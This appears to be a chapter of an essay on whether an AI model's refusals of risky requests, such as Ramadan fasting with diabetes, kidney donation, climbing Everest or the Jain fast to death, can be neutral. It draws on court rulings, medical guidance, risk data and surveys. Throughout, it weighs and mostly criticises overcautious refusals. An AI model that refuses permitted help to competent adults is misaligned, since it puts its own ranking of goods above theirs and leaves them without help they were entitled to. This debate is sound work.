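Jains, members of an ancient Indian religion, believe that karma binds the soul to a cycle of birth and death, and they try to free it. Sallekhana, also called santhara, is a vow to give up food at the end of life while preparing spiritually for death. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Santhara* cites reports that about 200 very old or fatally ill Jains die this way each year. The vow is a harder case than a dangerous climb or a kidney donation because death is the expected result rather than a risk the person hopes to escape.

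In *Nikhil Soni v. Union of India* (2015), Jain organisations told the Rajasthan High Court that a person may take the vow only when facing old age, incurable disease, severe drought or some other unavoidable calamity, preferably after a frank discussion with a religious teacher. They compared dying to moving out of a rented house and into one's own. They said that someone who has taken the vow should not cling to life, but "equally he must not seek for death to come swiftly".

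They also distinguished the vow from suicide, which they described as a sudden and secret act by somebody in distress who wants to escape disgrace or pain. They said the vow is calm and public, and leaves "ample time for further reconsideration". This time to reconsider recalls Dworkin's suggestion that rational people would accept an enforced delay before a suicide. It is reassuring only if people who have taken the vow are free to abandon it.

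In Jain teaching, people feed and care for the body because they need it for a religious life, and they may let it die once it can no longer support one. For most of a Jain's life, health is therefore an all-purpose good in Rawls's original sense. Near the end, more is no longer better, as was true for the old woman bound for the shrine. Trying to gain an extra month might even distract a Jain from dying as she thinks she should.

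So the vow is a counterexample to the first step of the defence, at least for survival, but a weaker one for health. If a cure were found for a person's incurable disease, the condition that permitted the vow would no longer hold, and many Jains would presumably welcome the cure. Survival and health usually go together, but here a person may have a use for recovery and no use for being kept alive without it.

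### The litigation in India

Nikhil Soni, a lawyer in Jaipur, asked the High Court in 2006 to declare the practice illegal. He argued that it was suicide. He also alleged that families and neighbours force people to complete the vow, sometimes by physically restraining those who ask for food. If that happens, the authorities have a strong reason to intervene, however anyone ranks life against salvation. But the judges did not base their decision on coercion.

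In August 2015 the judges ruled against the practice on two other grounds. One was that Indian courts give constitutional protection to practices that are essential to a religion, and the judges found no scripture that made the vow the only route to salvation. That test is a poor measure of what the vow means to somebody who takes it. Becoming a monk is also optional in most religions, but it usually matters a great deal to those who do it.

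The judges' second ground was that the Indian constitution makes freedom of religion subject to public order, morality and health, and to other fundamental rights, including the right to life. They concluded that no religious practice, essential or not, could include taking one's own life. They ordered the state to treat the vow as attempted suicide and those who helped as accomplices.

Sharma's (2016) comment on *Nikhil Soni v. Union of India* describes resentment of the ruling among Jains across India. On 31 August 2015, three weeks after the ruling, the Supreme Court suspended it pending an appeal. No final judgment appears to have followed, and Jains still take the vow openly. In June 2026, Ramakrishnan's *From Engineer To Ascetic* reported the death of an 80-year-old monk who had taken it and described how his family and followers mourned him.

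Since the ruling, a new criminal code, in force from July 2024, has dropped the general offence of attempting suicide but kept the offence of abetting it. If the Supreme Court restored the High Court's view of the vow, the people most exposed to prosecution would be those who had helped someone keep it.

### What a ruling can and cannot settle

A court ruling is good evidence of how a legal system ranks goods when they conflict. The Rajasthan judges put life above religious freedom, while the European judges put a competent patient's decision above the state's interest in keeping her alive. Both courts called the right to life fundamental, so courts can agree that life matters a great deal and still disagree about what may outweigh it.

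The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because Pindo Mulla was refusing one treatment and hoping to recover, whereas a person who takes the Jain vow expects to die. Indian law also gives patients considerable freedom. According to the Rajasthan ruling, the Supreme Court said in 2011 that a person who knowingly refuses life-saving treatment commits no crime, but left open whether the same was true of refusing food.

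In a more recent French case, the patient gave survival more weight than his doctors did. A critically injured man had left written instructions to keep him alive even if he never regained consciousness, but doctors withdrew his treatment. Courthouse News reports that the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation of his right to life, because French law makes doctors consult widely and justify such decisions. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Medmoune v France* (2026), states have some latitude in balancing a patient's life and autonomy against other interests, including dignity. European human rights law therefore does not always put survival first, and it does not always let the patient decide how to rank it.

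A court ruling cannot show that a legal order ranks these goods correctly, or even neutrally, because judges apply constitutions and treaties that may already favour some ways of life. A ruling is also an unreliable guide to what believers think. The Rajasthan judges and the Jain organisations, for example, disagreed about what Jain tradition requires.

Pindo Mulla's case also differs from a request to an AI assistant for a training plan or a fasting schedule. She asked doctors not to do something to her body, while the user is asking for help, and a right to refuse treatment is not a right to assistance. The French patient's request was more like the user's, since he wanted other people to keep doing something for him. So a company could accept everything the Court decided in *Pindo Mulla* and still decline to help the climber, although that would not make its reasons neutral.

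### Diabetes and the Ramadan fast

Doctors who treat Muslims with diabetes face something closer to an assistant's choice, because their patients do ask for help. Islamic teaching excuses the sick from fasting in Ramadan. They can make up the days later or, if they are unlikely to recover, feed a poor person for each day missed. People need health to worship, as well as to work and look after their families. Even so, many people fast when their illness might excuse them.

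In *A population-based study of diabetes and its characteristics during the fasting month of Ramadan in 13 countries*, Salti and colleagues (2004) surveyed more than 12,000 people with diabetes. About 43 per cent of those with type 1 diabetes, who depend on insulin, fasted for at least fifteen days, as did about 79 per cent of those with type 2, the more common form. Babineaux and colleagues (2015) found that 94 per cent of the people with type 2 diabetes they studied fasted for at least fifteen days during Ramadan in 2010, and nearly two-thirds fasted every day.

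The harm is real. Salti and colleagues compared how often people had severe episodes of low blood sugar during Ramadan and in other months:

| Type of diabetes | Severe episodes per 100 people in an ordinary month | Severe episodes per 100 people in Ramadan |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 3 | 14 |
| Type 2 | 0.4 | 3 |

These figures come from people's recollections and records of a Ramadan in 2001, and treatment has improved since then. They are also averages, and the man who asks an assistant to help him plan could be at much higher or lower risk.

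The International Diabetes Federation and the Diabetes and Ramadan International Alliance try to work out which it is. Their joint guidance, *Diabetes and Ramadan* (2021), gives doctors a scoring system that covers such things as the type of diabetes, its treatment, past episodes of low blood sugar, kidney disease, physical labour and the length of the daily fast. The total puts a patient in one of three groups:

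| Score | Risk | Is fasting safe? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Low | Probably |
| 3.5 to 6 | Moderate | Uncertain |
| Above 6 | High | Probably not |

Doctors should advise patients in the high-risk group not to fast. But the two organisations know that some of these patients will fast anyway, and recommend that they see a doctor well before Ramadan, get their medicines adjusted and check their blood sugar often. These patients should also agree to break the fast if their blood sugar falls below 70 milligrams per decilitre or rises above 300, or if they feel ill.

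A doctor who follows this guidance can tell the patient that the fast is a bad idea and still help him fast more safely. This comes close to Dworkin's requirement to use the least restrictive alternative. The doctor bases the advice on medical risk, and the patient decides whether his duty is worth that risk.

There is some evidence that such help works. Bravis and colleagues (2010) compared 111 people with type 2 diabetes in London, about half of whom had attended a session on fasting safely. Episodes of low blood sugar fell from nine to five among those who attended and rose from nine to 36 among those who did not. The study was small and not randomized, so those who attended may have been more careful to begin with. Even so, the results should worry a developer who wants an assistant to refuse to help the fasting man for his own safety, since he may fast anyway.

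Unlike a doctor, an assistant cannot examine a patient, measure his kidney function or see him again in two weeks. That is a good reason for it to send him to a doctor and to be careful about changing doses, but hardly a reason to refuse to discuss meals before dawn, warning signs or questions to ask at the clinic.

### Religious limits on self-denial

Someone defending the neutrality of protective refusals can fairly reply that most religions take health seriously, including those famous for self-denial. According to Buddhist tradition, the Buddha gave up extreme fasting because it had not brought him closer to enlightenment. Jewish law lets people break nearly any commandment to save a life, and requires a sick person to eat on Yom Kippur, the holiest fast of the year, if fasting would endanger them. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval Catholic theologian, held that nobody should fast so severely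 that the body lacks what it needs. Even the Jain organisations in the Rajasthan case insisted that their religion forbids suicide, and their conditions for the vow would exclude a healthy person of thirty.

A monk who ruins his health at twenty-five loses decades of prayer, and one who dies can no longer help the poor. Ascetics are a hard case for the claim that health is useful for nearly every plan of life, yet even they need to be alive and fairly well. The Jain vow to fast to death is a rare exception, and people take it when they have completed the rest of their plan.

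However, this reply supports only the claim that ascetics need enough health to practise, the minimum Feinberg had in mind when he wrote about welfare interests. Many of them give up health above that minimum, by sleeping little or eating once a day, because they think they gain something better.

The traditions also protect life for their own reasons, and those reasons limit the protection. Jewish law ranks saving a life above keeping the Sabbath because, believers hold, God wants people to live by the commandments. The same law requires a Jew to die rather than worship an idol or commit murder. Christians and Muslims honour martyrs. A developer could point to the wide agreement that life usually comes first, but that agreement ends roughly where a believer thinks something more important is at stake.

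The religious exemption may be the most useful thing an assistant could mention to the man with diabetes. He might not know how far it extends, or might be relieved to hear that a doctor's warning counts as a reason to use it. But he may know all this, have talked to his imam, and still believe he is well enough to owe God the fast. If an assistant then refused to help because Islam excuses him, it would be putting its own reading of his religion above his, much as the Rajasthan judges did when they told Jains that the vow was not essential to their religion.

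## Records of sacrifice and dangerous pursuits

Many people put something above their own health for non-religious reasons. Some give a kidney to a stranger, let researchers infect them with malaria, go on hunger strike in prison or climb Mount Everest. Doctors and officials have dealt with such people for decades, and their records show how much danger competent adults accept and how health institutions respond.

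### Giving away a kidney

Surgery to donate a kidney has become very safe. Massie and colleagues (2024), in *Thirty-Year Trends in Perioperative Mortality Risk for Living Kidney Donors*, found that 36 of the 164,593 people who gave a kidney in the United States between 1993 and 2022 died within 90 days. From 2013 to 2022, when keyhole surgery had largely replaced open surgery, five of 58,656 donors died, or 0.9 per 10,000. Over the full thirty years, men died at four times the rate of women. Donors with high blood pressure died about five times as often as those without it, though that comparison is based on only three deaths.

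Donors also have to live with one kidney. In *Long Term Outcomes in Living Kidney Donors Over 30 Years*, Krättli, Buess and colleagues (2026) followed 1,863 Swiss donors for a median of 12 years. Three donors ended up on dialysis. The study left out 383 other donors because their records covered less than five years or too few check-ups, so it may have missed some bad outcomes.

It is harder to say how much of the long-term risk comes from donating. *Evaluating Risk in Kidney Living Donors* cites Swedish and American studies in which donors outlived the general population, but we would expect this because hospitals accept only healthy donors. Donors appear to do worse when compared with healthy non-donors. *Changes in Kidney Function Following Living Donor Nephrectomy* describes an Oslo study of 1,901 donors that found about eleven times the usual rate of kidney failure. But most of those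 donors were close relatives of the patients and may have shared a tendency to kidney disease. Krättli and colleagues cite a review that estimated a fivefold increase, but the studies it used had serious risks of bias.

A small risk can increase greatly and still be small. According to *Long-Term Outcomes of Living-Related Kidney Donors Over 26 Years*, a donor's chance of kidney failure is generally below 1 per cent 15 years after donation. That is less reassuring to a 25-year-old donor, who may live another sixty years.

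Transplant centres turn some volunteers away because of such figures. The standard is more flexible than one surgeon suggested in telling the Associated Press (2024) that "either you're perfect or you're not". International guidelines accept donors whose high blood pressure is under control and has not damaged their organs, and 15.5 per cent of the Swiss donors took medicine for it. Surgeons are also accepting more older donors, because they can more easily predict that an older person will not outlive the remaining kidney. If that kidney fails, the donor gets priority for a transplant.

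Hospitals sometimes refuse competent adults who offer to donate an organ, for the donors' own safety, and a defender of protective refusals could cite this as a precedent. But a surgeon who accepts a donor has to cut into a healthy person, which is a reason for caution that an assistant does not have. The surgeon also examines the particular person before refusing.

Surgeons also don't seem to apply the same limit on risk to every donation. *Three Decades of Living Liver Donor Outcomes* found that 0.1 per cent of people who gave part of their liver died within 90 days, about five times the thirty-year rate for kidneys, although the risk has since fallen. Hospitals still accept liver donors, probably in part because liver failure has no treatment comparable to dialysis for kidney failure. If so, surgeons judge the danger to the donor partly by what the donation would achieve. An assistant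 that refused to help the woman who wants to give a kidney to a stranger would be stricter than the surgeons who would have to operate on her.

The donor's risk is still self-regarding, because the danger is to her own body even though someone else benefits. But that benefit makes a refusal harder to justify. If an assistant deters a climber from an ascent, only the climber loses something, whereas deterring a donor may deprive a stranger of years of life.

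It also makes her case weaker evidence against putting health first. Someone who cared only about health, and about everyone's equally, would want her to donate, because she will probably lose little and the stranger could gain a lot. Her choice shows that a person can reasonably put someone else's health before her own. To find out whether people put anything other than health first, we have to look at those who risk their health for a cause or to climb mountains.

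### Volunteering for an infection

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers, often to test a vaccine. *A Systematic Review of Human Challenge Trials, Designs, and Safety* (Adams-Phipps, Toomey and colleagues, 2022) covers 308 such studies published since 1980, with 15,046 participants and no reported deaths. In the studies that tracked serious harm, 23 of 10,016 volunteers (about 0.2 per cent) suffered it. One was a 21-year-old man who developed a heart-muscle disease, possibly because of the influenza he was given in the trial. His condition was stable about five years later.

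These numbers may understate the risk. About a third of the main group of studies gave no data on serious harm, and several of the reviewers work for 1Day Sooner, which campaigns for challenge trials. *An analysis of controlled human infection studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted 29 serious events among roughly 3,000 volunteers exposed to a pathogen, a rate closer to 1 per cent. The exposure may not have caused all of these events.

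Researchers reduce the danger mainly by choosing whom to infect. *Minimal transmission in an influenza A (H3N2) human challenge-transmission model* describes a 2013 influenza trial in which researchers screened 496 volunteers, quarantined 166 and found 127 suitable. Quarantine also protects other people, who would otherwise share the risk. *An Ethical Analysis of Public Attitudes towards Controlled Human Infection Studies* reports a Singapore survey in which 72 per cent of respondents said they would worry about passing the virus to family and friends.

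Why do people volunteer? Marsh, Magalhaes and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing altruistic motivation in potential volunteers for SARS-CoV-2 challenge trials*, surveyed 1,911 people who had offered early in the pandemic to catch COVID-19 for research. Almost 96 per cent put helping others among their top three reasons, and about 4 per cent put payment there. Compared with a control group, they were more willing to take risks for recreation but less willing to take risks with their health and safety. People who are careful about their health can therefore still be ready to risk it for a purpose they care about, and an assistant should not take a dangerous request as a sign that the user is careless. (Only a quarter of the volunteers contacted completed the survey, and none of them had yet had a chance to join a COVID-19 trial.)

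By contrast, healthy people who join early drug trials mainly weigh the money against the risk and inconvenience, according to *How to Optimize Healthy Volunteer Screening and Enrolment in Clinical Trials*. In *Public attitudes to a human challenge study with SARS-CoV-2*, nearly three-quarters of British respondents agreed that payment might lead people in financial difficulty to volunteer without fully considering the danger. This concern is about whether poor people choose freely, and researchers can respond to it without deciding how much weight to give health.

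Research ethics may also limit risk. *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* examines whether a trial stays below a limit that would apply even to a valuable study with willing participants. Such a limit overrides a volunteer's own weighing, and the usefulness of health for every plan is not enough to determine where to set it. Researchers have other reasons for a limit, though, because they cause the infection themselves and a single death could turn the public against later trials.

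### Doctors and hunger strikers

A hunger striker sacrifices health for a cause. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Malta on Hunger Strikers* (1991, last revised in 2017) sets ethical rules for doctors who care for hunger strikers, most of whom are in prisons and detention centres. The Association observes that hunger strikers rarely want to die, although some are prepared to.

Its main rule is that doctors must respect a competent person's decision "even where this will predictably lead to harm". Forced feeding of a competent person is "never ethically acceptable", even if the doctor means well. If a hunger striker clearly refuses treatment and then loses consciousness, the refusal normally still stands. Doctors may override it in rare cases, for example when they think somebody forced the striker to sign it. If they revive a striker who then insists on continuing the strike,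 they should respect that decision and may let the person die.

The declaration contains a good deal of concern for health. Doctors should:

- check that the striker is mentally competent, and talk in private to make sure that nobody is applying pressure
- explain in plain language what starvation does to the body, and ask the striker to explain it back
- describe ways to reduce or delay the damage, such as drinking more and taking thiamine (vitamin B1)
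- ask every day whether the striker wants to go on

The advice about thiamine matters most here because a doctor who gives it does more than leave the striker alone. The doctor helps the striker starve more safely, and possibly for longer. Doctors do something similar for patients with diabetes who insist on fasting during Ramadan. The Association also forbids doctors to make treatment conditional on ending the strike.

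A doctor whose conscience will not allow this must say so at the outset and refer the striker to a doctor who can accept it. A company might want its assistant to do something similar, by declining and naming a better source of help. But a doctor who steps aside for reasons of conscience is openly acting on a personal moral view and does not claim to be neutral.

Courts have not gone as far as the Association. According to *The Role of Doctors in Hunger Strikes* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights has held that force-feeding to save a life is compatible with a state's duty to protect life. A government may have special duties to people it detains, since it controls their food and medical care and may be the target of their protest. An AI company has no comparable responsibility for its users.

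### How dangerous is Everest?

A mountain's death rate depends on which climbers are counted. Dividing deaths by successful ascents makes a mountain look more dangerous than it is, because many climbers turn back. Huey, Carroll and colleagues (2020), in *Mountaineers on Mount Everest*, counted paying climbers on their first attempt who went above base camp in spring on a standard route. Of these climbers, 1.6 per cent died in the period from 1990 to 2005 and 1.0 per cent in the period from 2006 to 2019. These are rates for ordinary years, because the researchers left out 2014 and 2015, when an avalanche and an earthquake stopped the climbing.

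More recent figures also suggest a falling risk. *Everest by the Numbers* (Arnette, 2026) gives a rate of about 0.69 deaths per 100 people above base camp between 2015 and 2025, counting both hired workers and clients. In spring 2026, a record 1,008 people reached the top and five died, according to Arnette's (2026) season summary.

| Activity | People counted | Deaths per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a kidney | 58,656 US donors, 2013–2022, within 90 days | 0.9 |
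| Infection trials | 15,046 participants, studies published 1980–2021 | None reported |
| First attempt on Everest | 3,408 paying climbers, 2006–2019 | About 100 |
| First attempt on Everest at 60 or over | 148 paying climbers, 2006–2019 | About 410 |

A first attempt on Everest is thus more than a hundred times as likely to kill someone as donating a kidney. Scuba diving seems much closer in risk to donating a kidney. *Increasing the Supply of Kidneys for Transplantation*, from 2014, puts deaths from diving at about 0.02 per cent (2 per 10,000), though that figure would mean something very different for a single dive than for a year of diving. Few people would want an assistant to refuse to help plan a diving holiday. If the risks are similar, anyone who wants it to refuse to help a kidney donor needs a reason other than the size of the risk.

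*Mortality in Different Mountain Sports Activities Primarily Practiced in the Summer Season* reports that deaths are rare in indoor and sport climbing, where climbers clip their ropes to fixed bolts, and more of a concern in ice climbing and mountain climbing. We can't tell from these figures how likely the climber in our third request is to fall. That depends on the climber's skill on that route without a rope, which the climber probably knows more about than an assistant could learn from the sport's averages.

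The risks of an Everest expedition also don't fall only on the climber who chooses to go. Of the 339 people who had died on the mountain by the end of 2025, about 130 were hired workers, most of them Sherpas. In May 2026 Dawa Sherpa, 52, disappeared on the way down after his client got frostbite. He had fallen into a crevasse and spent two days there before crawling out and making his own way down through the icefall. ExplorersWeb's *Everest 2026* (2026) reports that Sherpas and guides are now demanding change. The workers agree to the job, but many need the money. An assistant that declined to plan an Everest trip because of the danger to workers would be protecting other people rather than the user.

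### Danger as a cost, and danger as part of the value

Most people on Everest seem to treat danger as a drawback. More than 95 per cent of summit attempts use bottled oxygen, and nearly 99 per cent of successful ascents have followed one of the two standard routes, where workers fix ropes in advance. The death rate on other routes is roughly twice as high.

The climbers who refuse oxygen may not be the counterexample they appear to be. By Arnette's count, about 1.2 per cent of those who tried without it died, compared with 1.0 per cent of those who used it. Their chance of reaching the summit was 4 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for those who used oxygen. The death rates are only roughly comparable, since many who climbed without oxygen probably turned back before the most dangerous part of the mountain. Still, these climbers have clearly chosen a harder climb, and they may accept the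 extra danger only because it comes with the difficulty.

Their behaviour in bad conditions supports this reading. In 2026, Tyler Andrews wanted to set a speed record without oxygen, but used it when the weather turned blustery, a decision Arnette calls the smart move. Saulius Damulevicius, climbing alone and without oxygen, turned round at 8,400 metres, less than 500 metres below the top. Both gave up some or all of what they had come for.

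Oliver Foran, who travelled from the Indian coast to the summit by bicycle and on foot, explained his climb without mentioning danger. He had struggled with his mental health after his mother died of brain cancer, and said that mountaineering "showed me what I'm capable of". A hard climb with no chance of death might have shown him the same thing, unless part of what he learned was that he could stay calm when a mistake would kill him.

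Some people take up dangerous pursuits because of the danger. The sociologist Stephen Lyng called such pursuits "edgework" because they involve using skill to stay just short of disaster. Ebert and Robertson argue that meeting danger well can be valuable in itself. Their argument applies to climbers who seek danger, and it probably fits someone who climbs without a rope better than a client on fixed lines. Excitement attracts people to medical research too. One person interviewed for *Mixed-methods study assessing the acceptability and feasibility of Human Challenge Studies* said that catching COVID-19 in a trial would have made "a great story to tell".

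Which kind of help is useful to a climber depends on whether the climber sees danger as a drawback or as part of the climb's value. A climber who sees it as a drawback will welcome a safer route or a better forecast. One who values it will accept some precautions and turn down others, and only the climber can say which. An assistant can suggest a rope to both without taking sides, but if it refuses to help unless they use one, it has decided for the climber that the danger adds nothing worth having.

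### Precautions that leave the choice open

These institutions do much to protect people without refusing them. They tell people the risk in numbers, look for signs of pressure and keep checking on them afterwards. Some transplant centres also ask people who offer a kidney to a stranger to wait before committing. Climbing advice is usually about equipment. The review of mountain sports recommends that climbers wear helmets and check their partners' harnesses and knots.

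Nepal's parliament is considering a bill that would go further, giving Everest permits only to people who have already climbed a 7,000-metre peak in the country. The rule would both test clients and delay them, since most would need an extra expedition first. Arnette thinks it could cut permits by 40 to 60 per cent. A milder version from the mid-1990s lasted only a couple of seasons, because climbers stayed away and operators complained.

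The reasons for the bill are mixed. The Nepali news site Ekantipur (2026) reports that the tourism minister defended the 7,000-metre rule as a way to relieve crowding on the mountain. The Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) lists safer climbing, shorter queues and more income for Nepal among the aims of the proposed changes. In September, the Sputnik news agency (2026) reported that lawmakers were still debating how much experience to require and that the rule was unlikely to take effect before spring 2027.

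There is surprisingly little evidence that the rule protects the climbers themselves. Huey and colleagues found that experience on other Nepalese peaks made climbers more likely to reach the summit but made no detectable difference to their risk of dying. Their data did not cover experience in the Alps, Alaska or the Andes, so they cannot show that experience is useless. But Dworkin would put the burden of proof on the government, which would struggle to meet it with these figures. A rule against crowding needs a different defence, because queues and rubbish affect everybody on the mountain.

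### Why donors and climbers need to be healthy

Almost everyone in these records needs good health for what they do. Surgeons turn away donors with weak kidneys, and researchers who deliberately infect volunteers accept only healthy ones. On Everest, paying climbers aged 60 and over die more than four times as often as younger ones. Even a hunger strike depends on the value of life, since it puts little pressure on officials who do not care whether the striker dies. A defender of the argument can fairly cite all of this as support for its first step, that health is useful for any plan.

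It can even justify turning a climber back. Two Indian climbers died descending from the summit in May 2026 after reportedly feeling unwell on the way up. Arnette thinks their guides should have stopped them. A sick climber near the top lacks the health the climb requires and may be too short of oxygen to think clearly. A guide who insists on going down is serving the climber's own plan, because that plan presumably included returning alive.

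A transplant centre checks that a woman's kidneys are in excellent condition so that a surgeon can remove one. Her good health makes the donation possible, and donating uses some of it up. It would be odd to tell her not to donate because she needs healthy kidneys to be a donor. Similarly, if a climber has trained for years and is in the best shape of their life, their fitness is a reason to attempt the climb now, if they are ever going to.

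### What a choice reveals

People with very different values can make the same choice, so their actions are an unreliable guide to what they value. One person volunteers for an infection trial to save lives and another for the excitement. Others in the British interviews thought a trial might be the safer way to catch COVID-19 because doctors would be watching, which is reasoning that puts health first.

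Family ties make the kidney records harder to interpret. Only ten of the 1,863 Swiss donors gave a kidney purely out of altruism, while most gave to a partner, parent, child or sibling. Some may have felt unable to refuse, and others may have wanted to keep someone they could not imagine living without. People also misjudge risks, and a client who thinks guides have made Everest safe has not knowingly accepted a 1 per cent chance of death.

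Even a free and well-informed choice to take a risk shows only the minimum value a person places on the goal. By the formula for when a risk is worth taking, a woman who gives a kidney at today's surgical risk shows that the gift is worth more to her than about one ten-thousandth of the rest of her life. She also accepts pain, weeks of recovery and some long-term risk. A climber who accepts a 1 per cent risk of death on Everest shows that the ascent is worth more to him than about a hundredth of the rest of his life. Both might well decline if the danger were ten times greater. A hunger striker who is ready to die shows a much higher minimum, but some strikers may be counting on the authorities to give in first.

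People who stay at home do not necessarily care more about their health than people who climb dangerous mountains. Two friends might value survival equally, but only one goes to Everest because only one loves mountains. If that friend understood and accepted the risk, an assistant that refused to help would need its own view of how much climbing a mountain can be worth.

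## Surveys: how much life people would trade for other things

A climber's decision to attempt Everest shows the least the ascent is worth to him, but not how much more danger he would have accepted. Researchers can look for that limit by asking people to imagine increasing sacrifices until they refuse. They can also question people who will never climb a mountain or choose to have surgery. If nearly everyone stopped at the same point, a company could base its assistant's refusals on a view its users already share about how health ranks against other goods.

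### What people say they value

*What Makes Life Meaningful?* (Silver, van Kessel and colleagues, 2021), a survey by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, asked 18,850 adults in 17 advanced economies what they found "meaningful, fulfilling or satisfying" in their lives. People answered in their own words, and coders sorted the answers into 20 topics. Family came first in 14 of the 17 places. Health was in the top three in about a third of the 17, but the share who mentioned it ranged from 48 per cent in Spain, where it came first, to 6 per cent in Taiwan.

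People in Taiwan may still care a lot about their health. Someone who talks about her grandchildren may be taking her health for granted, and in the typical country about a third of respondents named only one topic. The share of people who mention health also depends on how many topics they name. In South Korea, where at least half named only one, health ranked second even though only 17 per cent mentioned it.

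Silver and colleagues discuss health in a chapter on the conditions that make a meaningful life possible, alongside money and freedom. Some respondents saw it the same way, including a Spanish man of 47 who wanted "mainly to be healthy and then to have a job". These answers give some support to the claim that health is useful for nearly any plan, but how often people mention a good does not measure how much they would give up for it. About 15 per cent of Americans mentioned religion or God, compared with no more than 5 per cent anywhere else surveyed, but we can't tell how many of those Americans would keep a dangerous fast.

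In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues tested whether people want as much as possible of a good thing when they can have it without giving anything up. In the first of two studies, 2,392 adults in nine places chose their ideal level of health on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant completely healthy. Only a little over a third chose 100. The median age to which participants wanted to live was 90 if they aged normally and 120 if a magic pill kept them young. With the pill, 29 per cent wanted to live for ever.

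The second study covered 6,239 people in 27 places. Without the pill, the median ideal lifespan was between 80 and 95 years in every place. With it, the medians ranged from 100 years in Japan, India and several other Asian countries to 500 in Spain and Peru.

Many people, then, do not want as much life as they can get, even when they give up nothing for it. The answers about lifespan are better evidence of this than the answers about health. Some people avoid the ends of any scale, and a person who chose 90 for health might still accept the last ten points if a doctor offered them.

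### The time trade-off and the standard gamble

Neither survey made people choose between health and something else. Health economists have two standard methods that do, whose results they use to calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs).

In the time trade-off, people say how many years of life they would give up to spend the rest in full health. *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?* (Stalmeier and Roudijk, 2024) gives the example of someone who finds seven years in good health just as attractive as ten years in a wheelchair. This person is willing to give up three years of life for good health, so a year in a wheelchair is worth 0.7 of a healthy year to them.

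The standard gamble uses a risk of death instead of a certain loss of years. Suppose a treatment would either restore the wheelchair user to full health or kill them at once. They would accept it at a 5 per cent risk of death, refuse it at 15 per cent, and be unable to decide at 10 per cent. Life in the wheelchair is then worth 0.9 to them, because it is as good as a 90 per cent chance of full health. The two methods can give different values for the same person, as they do here, partly because many people dislike gambling with their lives.

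The standard gamble has the same structure as the climber's decision, with a cure in place of the ascent. If life in the wheelchair is worth L = 90 and the cure would add G = 10, the earlier formula gives p/(1 − p) = 10/90, so the highest acceptable risk, p, is 10 per cent.

Values can also fall below zero, because some people consider certain states worse than being dead. To measure these values, researchers can put some healthy years before the bad ones. Suppose they offer ten healthy years followed by ten in severe pain, and somebody finds this as good as six healthy years followed by death. That person would give up four healthy years to avoid ten painful ones, so each painful year is worth −0.4 healthy years.

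### How much patients disagree

Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998), in *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, asked 414 patients in four academic medical centres a time trade-off question. On average, the patients thought a year in their current health was worth 9.7 months in excellent health, so they would have given up 2.3 months to be in excellent health. But 69 per cent would give up one month at most and 6 per cent would give up at least 11.5 months, so at most a quarter can have given an answer near the average.

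Feeling well does not fully explain the majority's reluctance to give up time. Only 31 per cent of the patients rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, and those ratings weakly predicted their answers. Patients who would give up less time were also more likely to want doctors to resuscitate them, which suggests their answers were sincere. Tsevat's explanation, in the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, is that sick people adapt to conditions they once thought they could not bear.

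Other patients think survival matters less, at least when they imagine future disabilities. Rubin, Buehler and Halpern asked 180 seriously ill patients in a Philadelphia hospital to compare various disabilities with death. One of the researchers describes the results in *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, an article for CHIBE, a University of Pennsylvania research centre. A large proportion said that being bedridden, constantly confused or dependent on a breathing machine would be no better than death, and a majority said the same of incontinence. Most had not experienced these conditions, however, and might adapt to them if they did. The word "incontinence" may also have made some patients think of a general decline.

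Thomsen, Trigui and colleagues asked 202 survivors of head and neck cancer in Kiel how far they agreed with nine statements about length and quality of life (*Living longer or living better*, 2026). About 53 per cent gave more importance to quality and 22 per cent to length, while 25 per cent had no clear preference. In the oldest group, those aged 70 and over, five times as many favoured quality as favoured length. The gap was smaller among survivors whose cancer had been more advanced.

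The survivors' answers depended a good deal on the wording. About 61 per cent mostly or completely agreed that they would accept a hard-to-bear treatment if it raised their chance of living longer by even one per cent. But 66 per cent agreed that if a burdensome treatment might not extend their lives, they would rather have one that put quality of life first. At least 54 of the 202 must have agreed with both statements, which are hard to reconcile because a treatment that adds only one per cent to the chance of living longer is very unlikely to extend a patient's life.

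Healthy people and younger patients also disagree about how much life they would trade for better health. Van Nooten and colleagues (2015) found in *Married with Children* that 599 respondents would prefer a shorter life in perfect health and 468 a longer life in imperfect health. To avoid the mildest of three health problems, respondents would give up 3.2 years on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6 years. In *What utility scores do mental health service users, healthcare professionals and members of the general public attribute to different health states?*, an online survey of those three groups, some participants would give up none of their ten years of life to avoid a condition, while others would give up all ten to avoid the same one.

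| People and question | Put length of life first | Put health or quality of life first |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients aged 80 and over, on their own health | 69% would give up at most 1 month in 12 | 6% would give up at least 11½ months in 12 |
| Mental health survey, on side effects of medicine | 20% would give up no years | 13% would give up all 10 |
| Mental health survey, on psychosis | 5% would give up no years | 49% would give up all 10 |
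| Head and neck cancer survivors, on treatment in general | 22% | 53% |

Some of this spread is noise. People answer strange questions hastily, and the survivors in Kiel show how easily a change of wording can change people's answers. But noise probably doesn't explain all of it, since the answers correlate with people's age and their wishes about resuscitation.

This disagreement is a problem for the defence of protective refusals, which has so far treated life and health as a pair, because these people are choosing between them. Suppose a man asks an assistant to help him prepare for an operation that would probably let him walk again but might kill him. The assistant would put his health first by helping and his survival first by refusing. Both goods are useful for nearly any plan of life, so the assistant cannot decide which to protect on that basis.

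Living longer is not always better for people in poor health, either. *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states* describes interviews with Australian adults. Almost half would accept poor health rather than die at once, but would prefer a shorter time in it to a longer one. The longest they would accept in very poor health ranged from three months to two years.

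### People who will not trade

Five people in the mental health survey gave up no time in any scenario, and seven gave up the maximum in every one. The answers of the five who gave up nothing are the strongest support for protective refusals in these surveys, because these people seem to think that survival matters more than any improvement in health.

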